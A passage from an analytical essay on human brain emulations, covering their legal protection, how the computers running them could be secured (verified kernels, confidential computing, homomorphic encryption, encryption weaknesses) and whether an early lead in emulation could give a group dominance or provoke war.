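Another possible reply is that states already protect people who cannot fight back. Infants and coma patients cannot overthrow a government, yet killing them is murder. So the ability to rebel cannot be the only reason governments respect rights. But infants have parents who can vote, sue and protest for them, and Chomanski expects emulations to have weaker bonds with their creators than children have with their parents. He also notes that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out farm animals, rats and mice. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), Caplan expected people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in video games.

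If Caplan is right about that, the law's protection of infants is little reason to expect it to protect emulations. But people might well feel differently about an emulation who had been their colleague or mother, and those who hoped to become emulations would have a selfish reason to want good laws. The political argument makes a strong case against relying on sympathy alone, particularly for emulations whom no outsider has met, though it doesn't show that sympathy must fail.

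Emulations as a group might have some power. In Hanson's forecast they do nearly all the work, so they would presumably operate the power stations, write the software and staff the police. A government could hardly ignore them if they went on strike. The argument that emulations cannot resist therefore applies mainly to those in closed servers with no outside role, and free emulations might be able to force governments to inspect those servers. It is less certain that they would, because some would own servers themselves and many would work for companies whose profits depended on keeping inspectors out.

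## Can the computers that run emulations be secured?

Whether these computers can be secured depends on who is trying to get in. A stranger on the internet, an employee with a badge and the company that owns the machine have very different access, so a defence that stops one may do nothing against the others. The evidence is fairly encouraging about keeping strangers out, at least for owners who take great care, but mostly discouraging about protecting emulations from the company that owns the machine.

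### Strangers, employees and hosts

A remote attacker starts with only a network connection, so he has to find a flaw in the software, get hold of a password or trick somebody into letting him in. Defenders must close those routes or catch him before he does much harm. If he wants Ines's saved state, he has to send a large file, which may give them time to catch him. If he only wants the processors, he can use them where they are, without sending anything large.

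Some insiders already have access to the computers, such as the technician who replaces broken disks or the engineer who has the administrator's password. The defence has to ensure that no one person can steal or alter an emulation. A host can encrypt the disks and store the keys elsewhere, require two people to approve any copying, and record both people's actions in a log that neither can change. Most hosts would have a good reason to do this, since a stolen copy would compete with the emulation they hire out.

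The host wrote those rules and can suspend them. It also employs the guards, keeps the log and can take a machine apart in private. To defend against the host, engineers would have to build a computer that hides some data from its owner and rejects some of the owner's commands. That is nearly the reverse of what they usually mean by security, and it would not stop the host from cutting the power.

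### What a proof about software can guarantee

Much of the good news about defending against remote attackers concerns seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so an attacker who takes it over controls everything on the machine. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points out that mainstream operating systems contain tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, each system has thousands of bugs. The seL4 kernel has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, because it does little except share out memory and processor time and keep programs separate.

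A program that small can be verified by mathematical proof. The designers wrote an exact specification of what the kernel should do, and in 2009 they completed a proof that its code, written in the programming language C, does that and nothing else. A computer checked every step. Later proofs show that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the software that translates one into the other. Others show that, under the specification, one program cannot alter another's data, deprive it of resources or obtain its secrets without permission. In 2026, according to the seL4 project's news page, the company Proofcraft finished the secrecy proof for 64-bit Arm processors.

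seL4 has a very good record in practice. The project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have turned up no case where the verified code departs from its specification. In 2021 the US military research agency DARPA invited hackers at a conference to steal a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

But a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. For Arm processors, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works correctly, that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices with direct access to memory work as intended. The secrecy proof doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something about another program from how long an operation takes.

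Faults have been found both in the assumptions behind seL4's proofs and in the code the proofs do not cover. According to the release notes for seL4 version 16, a bug could crash even verified versions on some older Arm processors, because the proof had assumed that a particular hardware operation was safe. The next version fixed a batch of security problems in code that the proofs do not cover, including a number that the AI company Anthropic had reported. This is good evidence for proofs as a method, since people and AI tools looked hard and found the faults outside the proved part, but it also suggests that a capable attacker would look there.

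An emulation's security would depend much more on the assumptions than a drone's does. Heiser says the proofs currently apply only to a single processor core, although work on several cores is in progress. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes that work and an effort to deal with timing leaks. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second would need very many cores, and probably thousands of graphics processors or similar chips with direct access to memory.

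It would also need much more software than a kernel. The first correctness proof took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, and Heiser estimates that the effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If the software that manages Ines's backups, senses and share of the processors had a specification ten times as large, a proof would take about 1,100 person-years. Splitting the specification into ten equal, independent parts would reduce that to 110, but real parts are never completely independent. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce this work. Their mistakes would do little harm, because the computer that checks the proof would reject any false step.

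None of this protects Ines from her host. When seL4 starts, it gives control of all the free memory to one initial program, which shares it out among the others and can take it back at any time. Whoever supplies that program decides who may read what. If the host has given itself permission to read Ines's memory, the proof guarantees that seL4 will allow it to do so.

### Eckersley's case for new hardware

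In August 2015, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy asked Peter Eckersley which security problems might take decades to solve. *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) records his view that truly secure systems would require engineers to rebuild hardware from the ground up, though he acknowledged that researchers disagreed about this.

One of his reasons was that a machine can leak secrets even if its software is flawless. Its running time, power use and radio emissions all vary with what it is computing, and chip designers accept some of this leakage in return for speed. An emulation could be especially exposed if its computing load varied with which neurons were firing. Somebody who rented part of the same chip might then learn something about what Ines was feeling, though nobody knows how much.

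His other reason was that every computer contains many smaller computers, some with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody had rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. For example, the chips that handle the radio connection in mobile phones had well-documented bugs that let attackers take over a phone remotely. He knew of no credible plan to build secure ones, "let alone secure in a way that users can verify". Ines would need such verification more than any phone owner does, because she cannot open the case and inspect the hardware herself.

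The interview is eleven years old, but its main point still holds. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that nobody can guarantee that a processor matches its published specification, and that if the hardware is faulty, "all bets are off". Defenders therefore rely on hardware they cannot fully check. We can infer much less from this about the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to break a system compared with what the defender must spend to protect it, because a flaw in a chip can exist for years and still be very expensive to exploit.

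Eckersley did not think secure hardware was impossible. He wanted researchers to predict what machines the most important AI systems would run on and start designing secure versions early. Human emulation is far enough away that such a project could be finished before it arrives. He also noticed that AI developers had more reason to be first than to be secure, and the same would be true of a company racing to produce the first emulation.

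### AI that finds flaws

AI could help owners secure even the large programs that nearly everyone uses and that have not been proved correct. Owners can search their own code for flaws before attackers see it, and once they have repaired a flaw everywhere, nobody can use it again. If owners repair flaws faster than new ones are introduced, attackers will gradually run out of flaws to exploit.

Something like this may have begun. According to Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, large software suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand in one month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These figures count repairs, so they do not show how many flaws remain or how quickly programmers are adding new ones.

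A repair also protects only the machines that install it. Installing repairs might be easier with emulations, since a host could pause an emulation while updating its machine, and the emulation would notice only that the clock had jumped. But emulations would also attack faster, so even a day's delay could give an attacker plenty of time to use the flaw.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders (summarised in Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that an attacking program gets a clear signal of success, because the break-in either works or doesn't, and that a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker. A defending program often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it is meant to protect. A person therefore has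 to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

That argument is about present-day AI, and emulation would weaken it. An emulated engineer would have a person's judgement and could answer for her decisions as a person does, but she would work a hundred times faster. The live system would still be fragile, but human slowness would no longer put the defenders at a disadvantage.

### AI that attacks

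The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had combined cheap AI models with software meant for testing a company's own defences. Compared with human attackers, these tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failure and cost little to run on a large scale. They could find a forgotten key in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

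Yet the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The agency said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the tools were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though later ones might not be. Attacking careless owners had thus become much easier, but the report contains little evidence that the same was true of careful owners.

News a week later was more worrying for careful owners. The UK's AI Security Institute builds practice networks to measure how well AI models can hack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest of these, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Practice networks lack the staff who would be watching a bank's network, so the result is better evidence of how good attackers have become than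 of how often they would win.

Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about war depends partly on owners who secure their computers carelessly, since a group could grow by stealing computing power from them even if the best-run data centres are never breached. Ines's safety depends on her host, and in one of those data centres she would be fairly safe from strangers. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives more reason to fear for property rights in computing power generally than for an emulation whose host spends heavily on security.

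### Weaknesses in the mathematics

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, so a thief who steals Ines's encrypted disks gains nothing unless he also has the key or can break the encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods.

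Two days earlier, an NCSC official had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

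A mathematical weakness changes the offence-defence balance differently from a software bug. A bug affects the programs that contain it, but a weakness in an algorithm affects everyone who uses that algorithm, and it can make feasible an attack that had seemed impossible. Defenders found this weakness, and a replacement was ready. Nothing in the announcement suggests that all encryption will fail, and it includes no estimate of what an attack would cost. In an article that the companies cite, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that such testing makes cryptography stronger, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

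But a replacement algorithm may come too late to protect an emulation. If a thief copied Ines's encrypted saved state in 2050 and somebody broke the algorithm in 2070, the thief could read and run her, even if her host had changed to a better algorithm in 2051. A credit card number would be worthless after twenty years, but Ines would wake up as the person she was in 2050. Encryption therefore has to protect an emulation for as long as anyone might want to run it.

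One precaution is to encrypt an emulation twice, with methods that depend on different mathematics, so that a thief has to break both. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, recommends combining methods this way in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group was reviewing a separate Anthropic result, a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. The attack needs a large quantum computer and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the weakest versions of the standards they examined. CIRG advises everyone to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, but to choose the highest security level they can support and to build systems that can change algorithms quickly.

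### Keeping secrets from the owner of the machine

Disk encryption protects Ines while she is stored, but not while she runs. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), companies often encrypt data on its way to a cloud server, but the server decrypts it to work on it. Eckersley thought it technically feasible to build systems that were "encrypted all the way down", but said that nobody did because they were less convenient. An emulation is being processed whenever it is awake, so under the usual arrangement its host can read everything.

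Confidential computing is meant to close this gap with special hardware. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the chip, so the machine's owner should see only meaningless numbers. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running. Ines could leave the key to her saved state with a lawyer. The lawyer's computer would get the signed statement from the host's chip, check that the chip was genuine and the program was the one Ines had approved, and only then send the key to the chip. If the host changed the program to spy on her, the statement would change and the lawyer's computer would not send the key.

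The chip works on unencrypted numbers internally, so this need not slow an emulation down much. But it means Ines has to trust the chip and its maker. In 2025, university researchers used fairly inexpensive equipment to defeat the protections of current server chips from leading makers. They needed physical access to the machine, and the makers replied that they had not promised their products would withstand physical attack.

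That answer may satisfy a bank that rents space from a large cloud company and mostly fears hackers and the occasional dishonest technician. It does not help Ines much, because her host has physical access and can take as long as it likes. Her host might need to succeed only once, since it could use a signing key taken from one genuine chip to pass off a fake chip as genuine. Confidential computing is therefore a weak defence against a determined host at present, though it is useful against strangers and some insiders.

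Fully homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the chip, because it lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from a hobbyist's newsletter called Dragonsphere Report, quotes an example from a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, in which you encrypt 4 and 5, add the encrypted numbers, and decrypt the result to get 9. The computer that does the addition never has access to the unencrypted numbers. "Fully" means that the method can combine any number of additions and multiplications, which is enough for any calculation. In principle, a host could run Ines for years without seeing any of her thoughts.

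The same reader, who had built a prototype of an encrypted neural network, said that the method either limits which operations you can use or takes far too long. Steps that depend on a threshold, such as a neuron firing when its voltage gets high enough, are especially awkward. An ordinary program can skip the work for any neuron that hasn't fired, but in an encrypted program the result of that check is itself encrypted, so the program has to do the work for every neuron every time.

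Suppose, for illustration, that the slowdown is a factor of 10,000. Ines would experience about 53 minutes a year on a computer that could otherwise run her at natural speed. Her host would need 10²² operations per second, instead of 10¹⁸, to restore that speed. She could not earn enough to rent that much computing power in an economy where wages are close to the cost of hardware.

A host that couldn't read Ines's encrypted data could still change or copy it. Homomorphic encryption lets anyone who has the encrypted data do arithmetic on it, including arithmetic that Ines hasn't agreed to. If the host knew which encrypted number stood for a simulated sedative, it could increase that number without being able to read it. An additional cryptographic proof can show an outsider that the host ran the right program, but this would take even more computing. The host could also run a copy of the encrypted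 Ines, who would live through whatever happened to her even though the host would learn nothing from her.

| Can the host... | Encrypted disks only | Confidential computing | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| read her thoughts while she runs? | Yes | Only by defeating the chip | No |
| change her mind while she runs? | Yes | Only by defeating the chip | Yes, but without seeing the result |
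| run a second copy of her? | Yes | Yes, unless an outsider must approve each start | Yes, but without seeing the result |
| pause or delete her? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Somebody also has to hold the key that decrypts Ines's words and work before they reach her customers. The encryption is pointless if the host holds it, and if her lawyer does, attackers can target the lawyer's computer instead.

The best-known forms of homomorphic encryption depend on structured lattices, as the new standards do, but usually on larger ones. The advantage of Anthropic's theoretical attack grows with the size of the lattice, so homomorphic encryption may have a smaller margin of safety against future quantum computers than the standards do. CIRG estimated the resources the attack would need against the standards, but not against homomorphic encryption. A host that archived the encrypted Ines could keep the file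 in case it can be decrypted later.

### What copying does to the odds

Even very good security becomes inadequate if an emulation has many copies and a thief needs only one. Suppose a clan keeps 1,000 copies of Ines in separate places, and each has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none is stolen in a year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 63%. With 100 copies it would be about 9.5%, and with 10,000 it would be almost certain.

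To keep the yearly risk for 1,000 copies to 1%, the clan would have to reduce the risk for each one to about 1 in 100,000. It might manage this against insiders by splitting the key. In the May 2015 interview, Open Philanthropy recorded Eckersley's similar idea for shutting down military drones with any few keys from a larger group. If starting a copy of Ines required three of five key holders, and each had an independent 1% chance of turning dishonest in a given year, the chance of three doing so would be about 1 in 100,000. But a thief who bribed one key holder might well bribe the others, and if three of them lost their keys, nobody could start that copy again.

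The risk of theft depends on how many separate places a thief could attack, so the clan could also lower it by keeping all 1,000 copies in one well-guarded vault. But a fire could then destroy them all. Spreading copies across more places makes Ines more likely to survive but also more likely to be stolen.

The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, and they often wouldn't be. If every vault runs the same software on the same chips, they all have the same flaws. Eckersley said in his August 2015 interview that a single design used by everyone can attract a lot of investment and be very hard to break into, but that a break-in compromises every system. He regarded it as an open question whether a variety of designs is safer.

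For emulations, the answer probably depends on which loss you are trying to prevent. Say the clan has ten vaults, and any one design has a 1% chance of failing in a year:

| | Chance that a thief gets at least one copy | Chance that all ten vaults fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten vaults with the same design | 1% | 1% |
| Ten vaults with independent designs | 9.6% | Practically zero |

One excellent design protects Ines's secrets and skills from a thief better than ten good ones, because he needs only one copy of her. Variety is much better protection against an enemy who wants to destroy her, since he has to reach every vault. It would also help an economy that depended on emulations, where a single flaw could otherwise stop nearly all the work in a city at once.

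Readers of Astral Codex Ten also suggested a hardware feature that might prevent copying. Small manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different, and a circuit can turn those differences into a key that nobody can reproduce on another chip. A saved state encrypted with that key would start only on the machine containing that chip. This could be a good defence against anyone who copies the data without taking the hardware. But if the chip broke, that saved state would be lost, so every backup would need its own chip.

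### Why a theft is permanent

A company that finds an intruder on its computers can remove him and use them again, but nobody can recover a stolen emulation this way, because the thief may have hidden other copies. Security good enough to keep the peace between countries could therefore still be too weak to protect an individual emulation.

The stolen copy would know everything Ines knew when the copy was saved. Ines could change her passwords once she discovered the theft, but the copy would still know about her employer's plans and her friends. The thief could also use the copy to predict Ines's decisions, for instance by trying different contract terms on the copy until he found some Ines would accept. The copy might refuse to help if she understood what was happening, so he would try to hide it from her.

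As precautions, Ines could keep her passwords on a separate device and never learn them. Her employer could show her its plans only when she needed them, and save her state before she read them. She could also have a friend check any important decision, since the thief would find it harder to rehearse a conversation with both of them if he had stolen a copy of only one. The copy would still reveal how she bargains and whom she trusts, but it would become less accurate as she changed.

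## Would secure computers remove the advantage of being first?

Secure computers would remove part of the advantage of having emulations first, but possibly not the largest part. A group that had emulations before its rivals could steal computing power, get more out of the computers it already owned, grow faster, think faster and keep its methods secret. Secure computers would prevent the theft, but they would do little to stop the group from using its own computers better, growing faster or thinking faster, and they may well help it keep its methods secret for longer.

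### Theft compared with growth

Suppose a leader owns 10% of the world's computing power when its first emulation starts running. If it can seize and keep half of everyone else's computers, it gains 45% and ends up with 55%. If theft is impossible, it still has 10%. So far, whether the leader dominates seems to depend on security.

Even if the leader can't steal computers, it can buy or build them. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that an economy in which machines replace workers might double every month, every week or even faster. Suppose the leader starts with 10% of the world's computing power and doubles it every two weeks, and its rivals get emulations twelve weeks later. By then, the leader's computing power will have doubled six times, growing 64-fold. If everyone else's stayed constant, the leader would have about 88% of the world's total.

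| Illustration: a leader that starts with 10% | Its share after twelve weeks |
|---|---|
| No theft, no growth | 10% |
| Seizes half of everyone else's computers, no growth | 55% |
| No theft, doubles every two weeks | 88% |
| No theft, buys every new AI chip in the world | About 33% |

The bottom row is much closer to what present factories would allow. To grow 64-fold, the leader would have to add more than six times as many computers as the whole world had at the start. The 2026 forum memo arguing that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI uses a forecast in which the world's stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, or by about 14 million every twelve weeks. A leader that bought all the chips added in twelve weeks would grow from 4 million to 18 million, and it could hardly do so without the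 sellers and their governments noticing.

Hardware supply would therefore limit growth for the first few months, however hard the emulations worked. Later they might learn to build chip factories much faster, and Hanson's forecast assumes something like this. If the rivals then grew at the same rate as the leader, everyone's share would stay the same and the rivals would never close the gap. The value of a head start depends on the growth rate during that head start. Hanson puts the present economy's doubling time at about 15 years, and at that rate a twelve-week head start would put the leader about 1% ahead.

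He also mentions an advantage from experience. The earliest emulations could fill many kinds of jobs before others arrived, and latecomers might find every trade already supplied. Security would protect this advantage by preventing rivals from pirating the trained workers and quickly catching up.

### More from the same machines

Even a leader that never acquired another computer would get more out of the ones it had. In his May 2015 interview with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley pointed out that a billionaire who leads people badly will probably end up with a bad organisation, however much he spends. An emulation could spend the money on copies of itself, which would share its aims and need less managing, so a thousand times the resources could give it a thousand times the capacity.

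Hanson expects speed to make managing easier too. He describes a firm of 341 people in which each boss has four subordinates. One emulation running 21 times as fast as the rest could do the work of the 21 most senior managers, which would remove the need for meetings among them.

If running costs are proportional to speed, as Hanson expects, a computer that can run 1,000 emulations at natural speed could instead run ten at a hundred times that speed. Those ten would get about 23 years of thinking out of a twelve-week lead. How much this would help depends on the task. Hanson says a race to write a piece of software would be over "in an instant". Faster thinking would not speed up a missile test or the pouring of a factory's foundations, so there 23 years of thought would help only by producing a better plan.

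Secure computers would thwart the ten if they spent their 23 years looking for ways to break into other people's machines, but would not stop them from designing weapons or preparing for a negotiation.

### Security and secrecy

Technological leads usually shrink because rivals hire the leader's staff, read its publications or steal its designs. The quickest way to catch up in emulation would be to steal the software and a few saved states, and good security would prevent this theft.

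In this rough illustration, theft raises the leader's computing power from a ninth of its rivals' to 1.2 times theirs, an elevenfold relative gain. If the leader's computing power doubles every two weeks, it can make the same gain without theft in about seven weeks. So if secure computers prevent the leader from stealing but also delay its rivals from catching up by an extra seven weeks, the leader is no worse off. If computing power doubles only once a year, the extra delay would have to be about three and a half years, and security is much more likely to reduce the lead overall.

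The leader's ability to steal depends on how well everyone else protects their computers, whereas its secrecy depends on how well it protects its own. A government could try to prevent the thefts without protecting the secrecy by helping ordinary data centres defend themselves while requiring emulation projects to admit inspectors, but it would have to know where the projects were.

### Why slow computers would help

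Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards an earlier arrival because slower processors would make the impact of emulation more gradual. If researchers finished the science when the largest data centre could run only one emulation at a tenth of natural speed, that emulation could do little work. Its owners would have to wait for better chips before they could run many copies or run them fast, and everyone else would have those years to respond. If the same science were finished twenty years later, on far better computers, the first project might begin with thousands of copies at a hundred times natural speed.

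They suggest more tentatively that scanning brains before understanding them may be safer. This makes sense because scans can be stored. If hundreds of people have been scanned by the time somebody works out how to turn a scan into a working model, the first emulations could be hundreds of different people with different loyalties. If scanning is the last technology to work, copies of the first person scanned could end up running on every available computer.

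That benefit depends on who holds the scans. If one company has the whole archive, it decides who wakes up and whom they work for, so a larger first population would not necessarily spread power more widely.

The two suggestions also conflict. Leaving the understanding until last gives chips more time to improve, which an early arrival is meant to prevent. To get both benefits, researchers would have to finish the scanning and then the models while their computers were still too slow to run more than a few people.

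### A hundred thousand possible futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how likely that order is by generating 100,000 random futures. For each one, a program drew a level of biological detail, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for the price of computing, and dates for the success of scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the budget could cover the computing and both scanning and neuroscience had succeeded. Among the futures where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

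Which ingredient came last matters more here than the dates. Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical data on the price of computing.

| Last to arrive | Main data | Alternative data | What Sandberg expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning, as researchers emulate small animals first |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A possible sudden breakthrough after a long period without visible progress |
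| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Possibly a few brains serving as templates for many emulations |

Sandberg also calculated how many emulations a million dollars would buy on the day the first one became possible. If hardware is the last technology to be ready, the number is at most one, by definition, and perhaps only a thousandth of one. If scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is typically below a thousand but sometimes runs into the billions. Those extreme cases occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and computers have had decades to improve. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take them.

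Early emulation on barely adequate hardware might also be hard to hide. In most of Sandberg's futures, the first emulation uses far more energy than a brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production. If neuroscience is the last required technology to be ready, and arrives late, an emulation could need very little power, and the project would be much easier to hide.

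Sandberg says his predictions need "a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses. Changing the data on computer prices makes neuroscience the most likely bottleneck instead of hardware. The model is therefore poor evidence about which will be ready last, but it shows that the order matters a lot. A leader that was waiting for better chips starts small and in public, while one that was waiting for neuroscience could start with an army of emulations.

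Events since 2014 make the second kind of leader look more likely. The 2026 memo estimates that one emulation at natural speed would need about 20,000 H100s, so the world's AI chips could already run about 2,000 emulations if anyone had the scans and the models. Scanning is far behind. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a single mouse brain would occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the results by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. AI may remove most of the manual checking, but the brain would still have to be sliced and imaged.

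Hardware could still be the bottleneck, because Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether a faithful emulation must include individual molecules. If it doesn't have to, the time when an early emulation would have run slowly may already have passed, in which case speeding up the research would no longer make the transition gradual.

Plentiful hardware might make it harder for a rich group to be first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book, Bostrom argues that it gives small projects a better chance. He doesn't find this comforting, because he expects small projects to be less careful about safety.

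### When striking first pays

An early lead is most dangerous if it gives somebody a reason to start a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that war destroys things both sides value. If two countries expect a war to end with a territory divided between them, they would do better to divide it the same way without fighting. So there is nearly always a bargain that both would prefer to war, and Fearon asks what stops them from reaching it.

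One answer is that neither side can trust the other to keep the bargain. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated meetings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate.

Let the whole stake be worth 1. Country A has a probability pf of winning if it strikes first and ps if it is struck, and war costs the two countries cA and cB, measured as fractions of the stake. A will keep the peace only if its share is at least pf − cA, which is what it can expect from attacking. B can expect 1 − ps − cB from attacking, so it will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than ps + cB. No division satisfies both of them when

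pf − ps > cA + cB.

In words, peace fails if the improvement in a country's chances from going first is larger than the two countries' combined costs of war.

Fearon wrote about states and armies, so applying his model to emulations is an extrapolation, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose two sides are disputing something worth 1, and each would win it with probability 0.7 if it struck first and 0.3 if it were struck first. If war causes each side losses of 0.25, attacking first is worth 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. An equal split gives each side 0.5, so both prefer peace. If both sides have good backups and war causes each of them losses of only 0.1, attacking first is worth 0.6. Each side then needs at least 0.6 to accept peace, and no division of 1 can give both sides that much.

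Groups that hardly mind losing nine-tenths of their members, as in Shulman's example, would lower the costs in the same way. But backups can also make a surprise attack less likely to succeed. If a country can restore its soldiers on surviving hardware, being struck first harms it less, and ps rises. Whether backups make war more likely depends on which effect is larger, and backups give very little protection to a country with no computers left to run them on.

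Secure computers help if the first strike would be a cyberattack. Suppose they bring the chances of winning to 0.55 for the side that strikes first and 0.45 for the other, a difference of only 0.1. Even if each side loses only 0.1 by fighting, an attack is then worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from an equal split, so an equal split is again stable. Secure software wouldn't reduce the advantage of striking first with a missile. In the same 2015 interview, Eckersley warned that emulations with reason to fear one another might attack first and that the fighting might escalate in unexpected ways, but he didn't say how they would attack.

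Fearon doubts that the extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, they did not conclude that war was unavoidable whatever they agreed. He says that conclusion would have been odd, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other quarrels harder to settle, because it leaves fewer agreements that both sides would keep. His argument is less reassuring about a technology that might arrive within a few weeks, since nobody has yet lived with it in peace.

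### Growing too fast to be trusted

A lead can also cause a war even if neither side would gain from surprise. Suppose that a leader and its rival would each have an even chance of winning today, but that after twelve weeks of growth the leader would win nine times out of ten. Count everything they will ever have to divide as 1, and suppose that a war would do the rival 0.25 worth of damage. If the rival fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If it waits, it could expect only 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 from fighting, so it will have to accept whatever the leader offers.

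The leader could promise to be generous, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was strong. The most it could hand over immediately is twelve weeks' worth of the stake, a tiny part of the whole, so the rival does better by attacking. A cost of 0.25, which was enough to deter the surprise attack, doesn't prevent this war.

Fearon argues that a declining state attacks mainly because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and may do so even if it never expects to be invaded. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies the same reasoning to advanced AI, where the first country to develop it might outgrow the rest of the world or undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate. The argument also applies to emulations if they can produce growth that fast. Secure computers would not help much, because the rival fears what the leader will lawfully build.

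Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving away part of its new strength. European powers used to do this by letting their rivals take compensating territory. A leader in emulation could give its rivals the software and some saved states of willing people. The gift would be convincing because the leader could not take it back. The rivals would still be short of experience and perhaps of computers, but the leader would no longer be the only one doubling.

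Secrecy would make such deals harder to reach. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own strength, and revealing how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

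An emulated army would be even harder to assess from outside, because a secure data centre looks the same whether it is running film effects or ten thousand military engineers. A leader might try to reveal its strength to get a better bargain and find that nobody believed it. Hanson's "safe" might solve this problem if both sides trusted the computer.

### If AI gets there first

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulations would extend the front-runner's lead, perhaps by enough to let it develop AI with little interference from anyone else. He also expects the later arrival of AI to be less explosive if emulations are already numerous and fast. *Superintelligence 27* questions whether a transition to emulations would itself be slower than one to AI.

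The 2026 memo instead predicts that AI will match people before emulation arrives. It predicts that emulation would then take at least about another year, even with that AI's help, because technicians would still have to grow neurons, slice brains and test the method on mice. By then, any serious rival would have as many artificial programmers and engineers as its computers could run.

By the memo's estimates, the first emulations would also be a poor investment. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, mainly because the chips' memory has to hold the state of every synapse. A leader with a tenth of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 200 emulations, or 250,000 to 500,000 copies of a leading AI model. Running one emulation for an hour would cost about $40,000 and produce one to five hours of work, for which a skilled human charges about $200 an hour.

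At those prices the 64-fold growth never begins, since an emulation has to earn more than its hardware costs before its owner can afford another. The speed advantage also shrinks. Every chip has to finish each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time before any chip can start the next, and according to the memo, this limits an emulation to about five times natural speed. A twelve-week lead would give Ines 60 weeks of thinking, compared with decades on Hanson's faster hardware. Rivals would therefore lose little if the leader kept its method secret.

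These rough calculations use present chips and prices. An emulation that arrived in 2060 might run on hardware thousands of times cheaper. It might also need much less hardware, because one estimate cited in the memo puts the brain's useful work at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, far fewer than simulating its biology would take. Engineers could perhaps train a smaller program to behave like Ines. The memo expresses doubt that the program would stay like her for months or years, though an owner who only wanted bridges might not care. But AI would run on the same cheap chips, and nobody would have to make it resemble a human brain. The first emulation would give its owner a decisive lead only if it could do something that rivals' AI could not do, or could not do as cheaply, and the memo makes a good case that ordinary mental work won't provide that lead.

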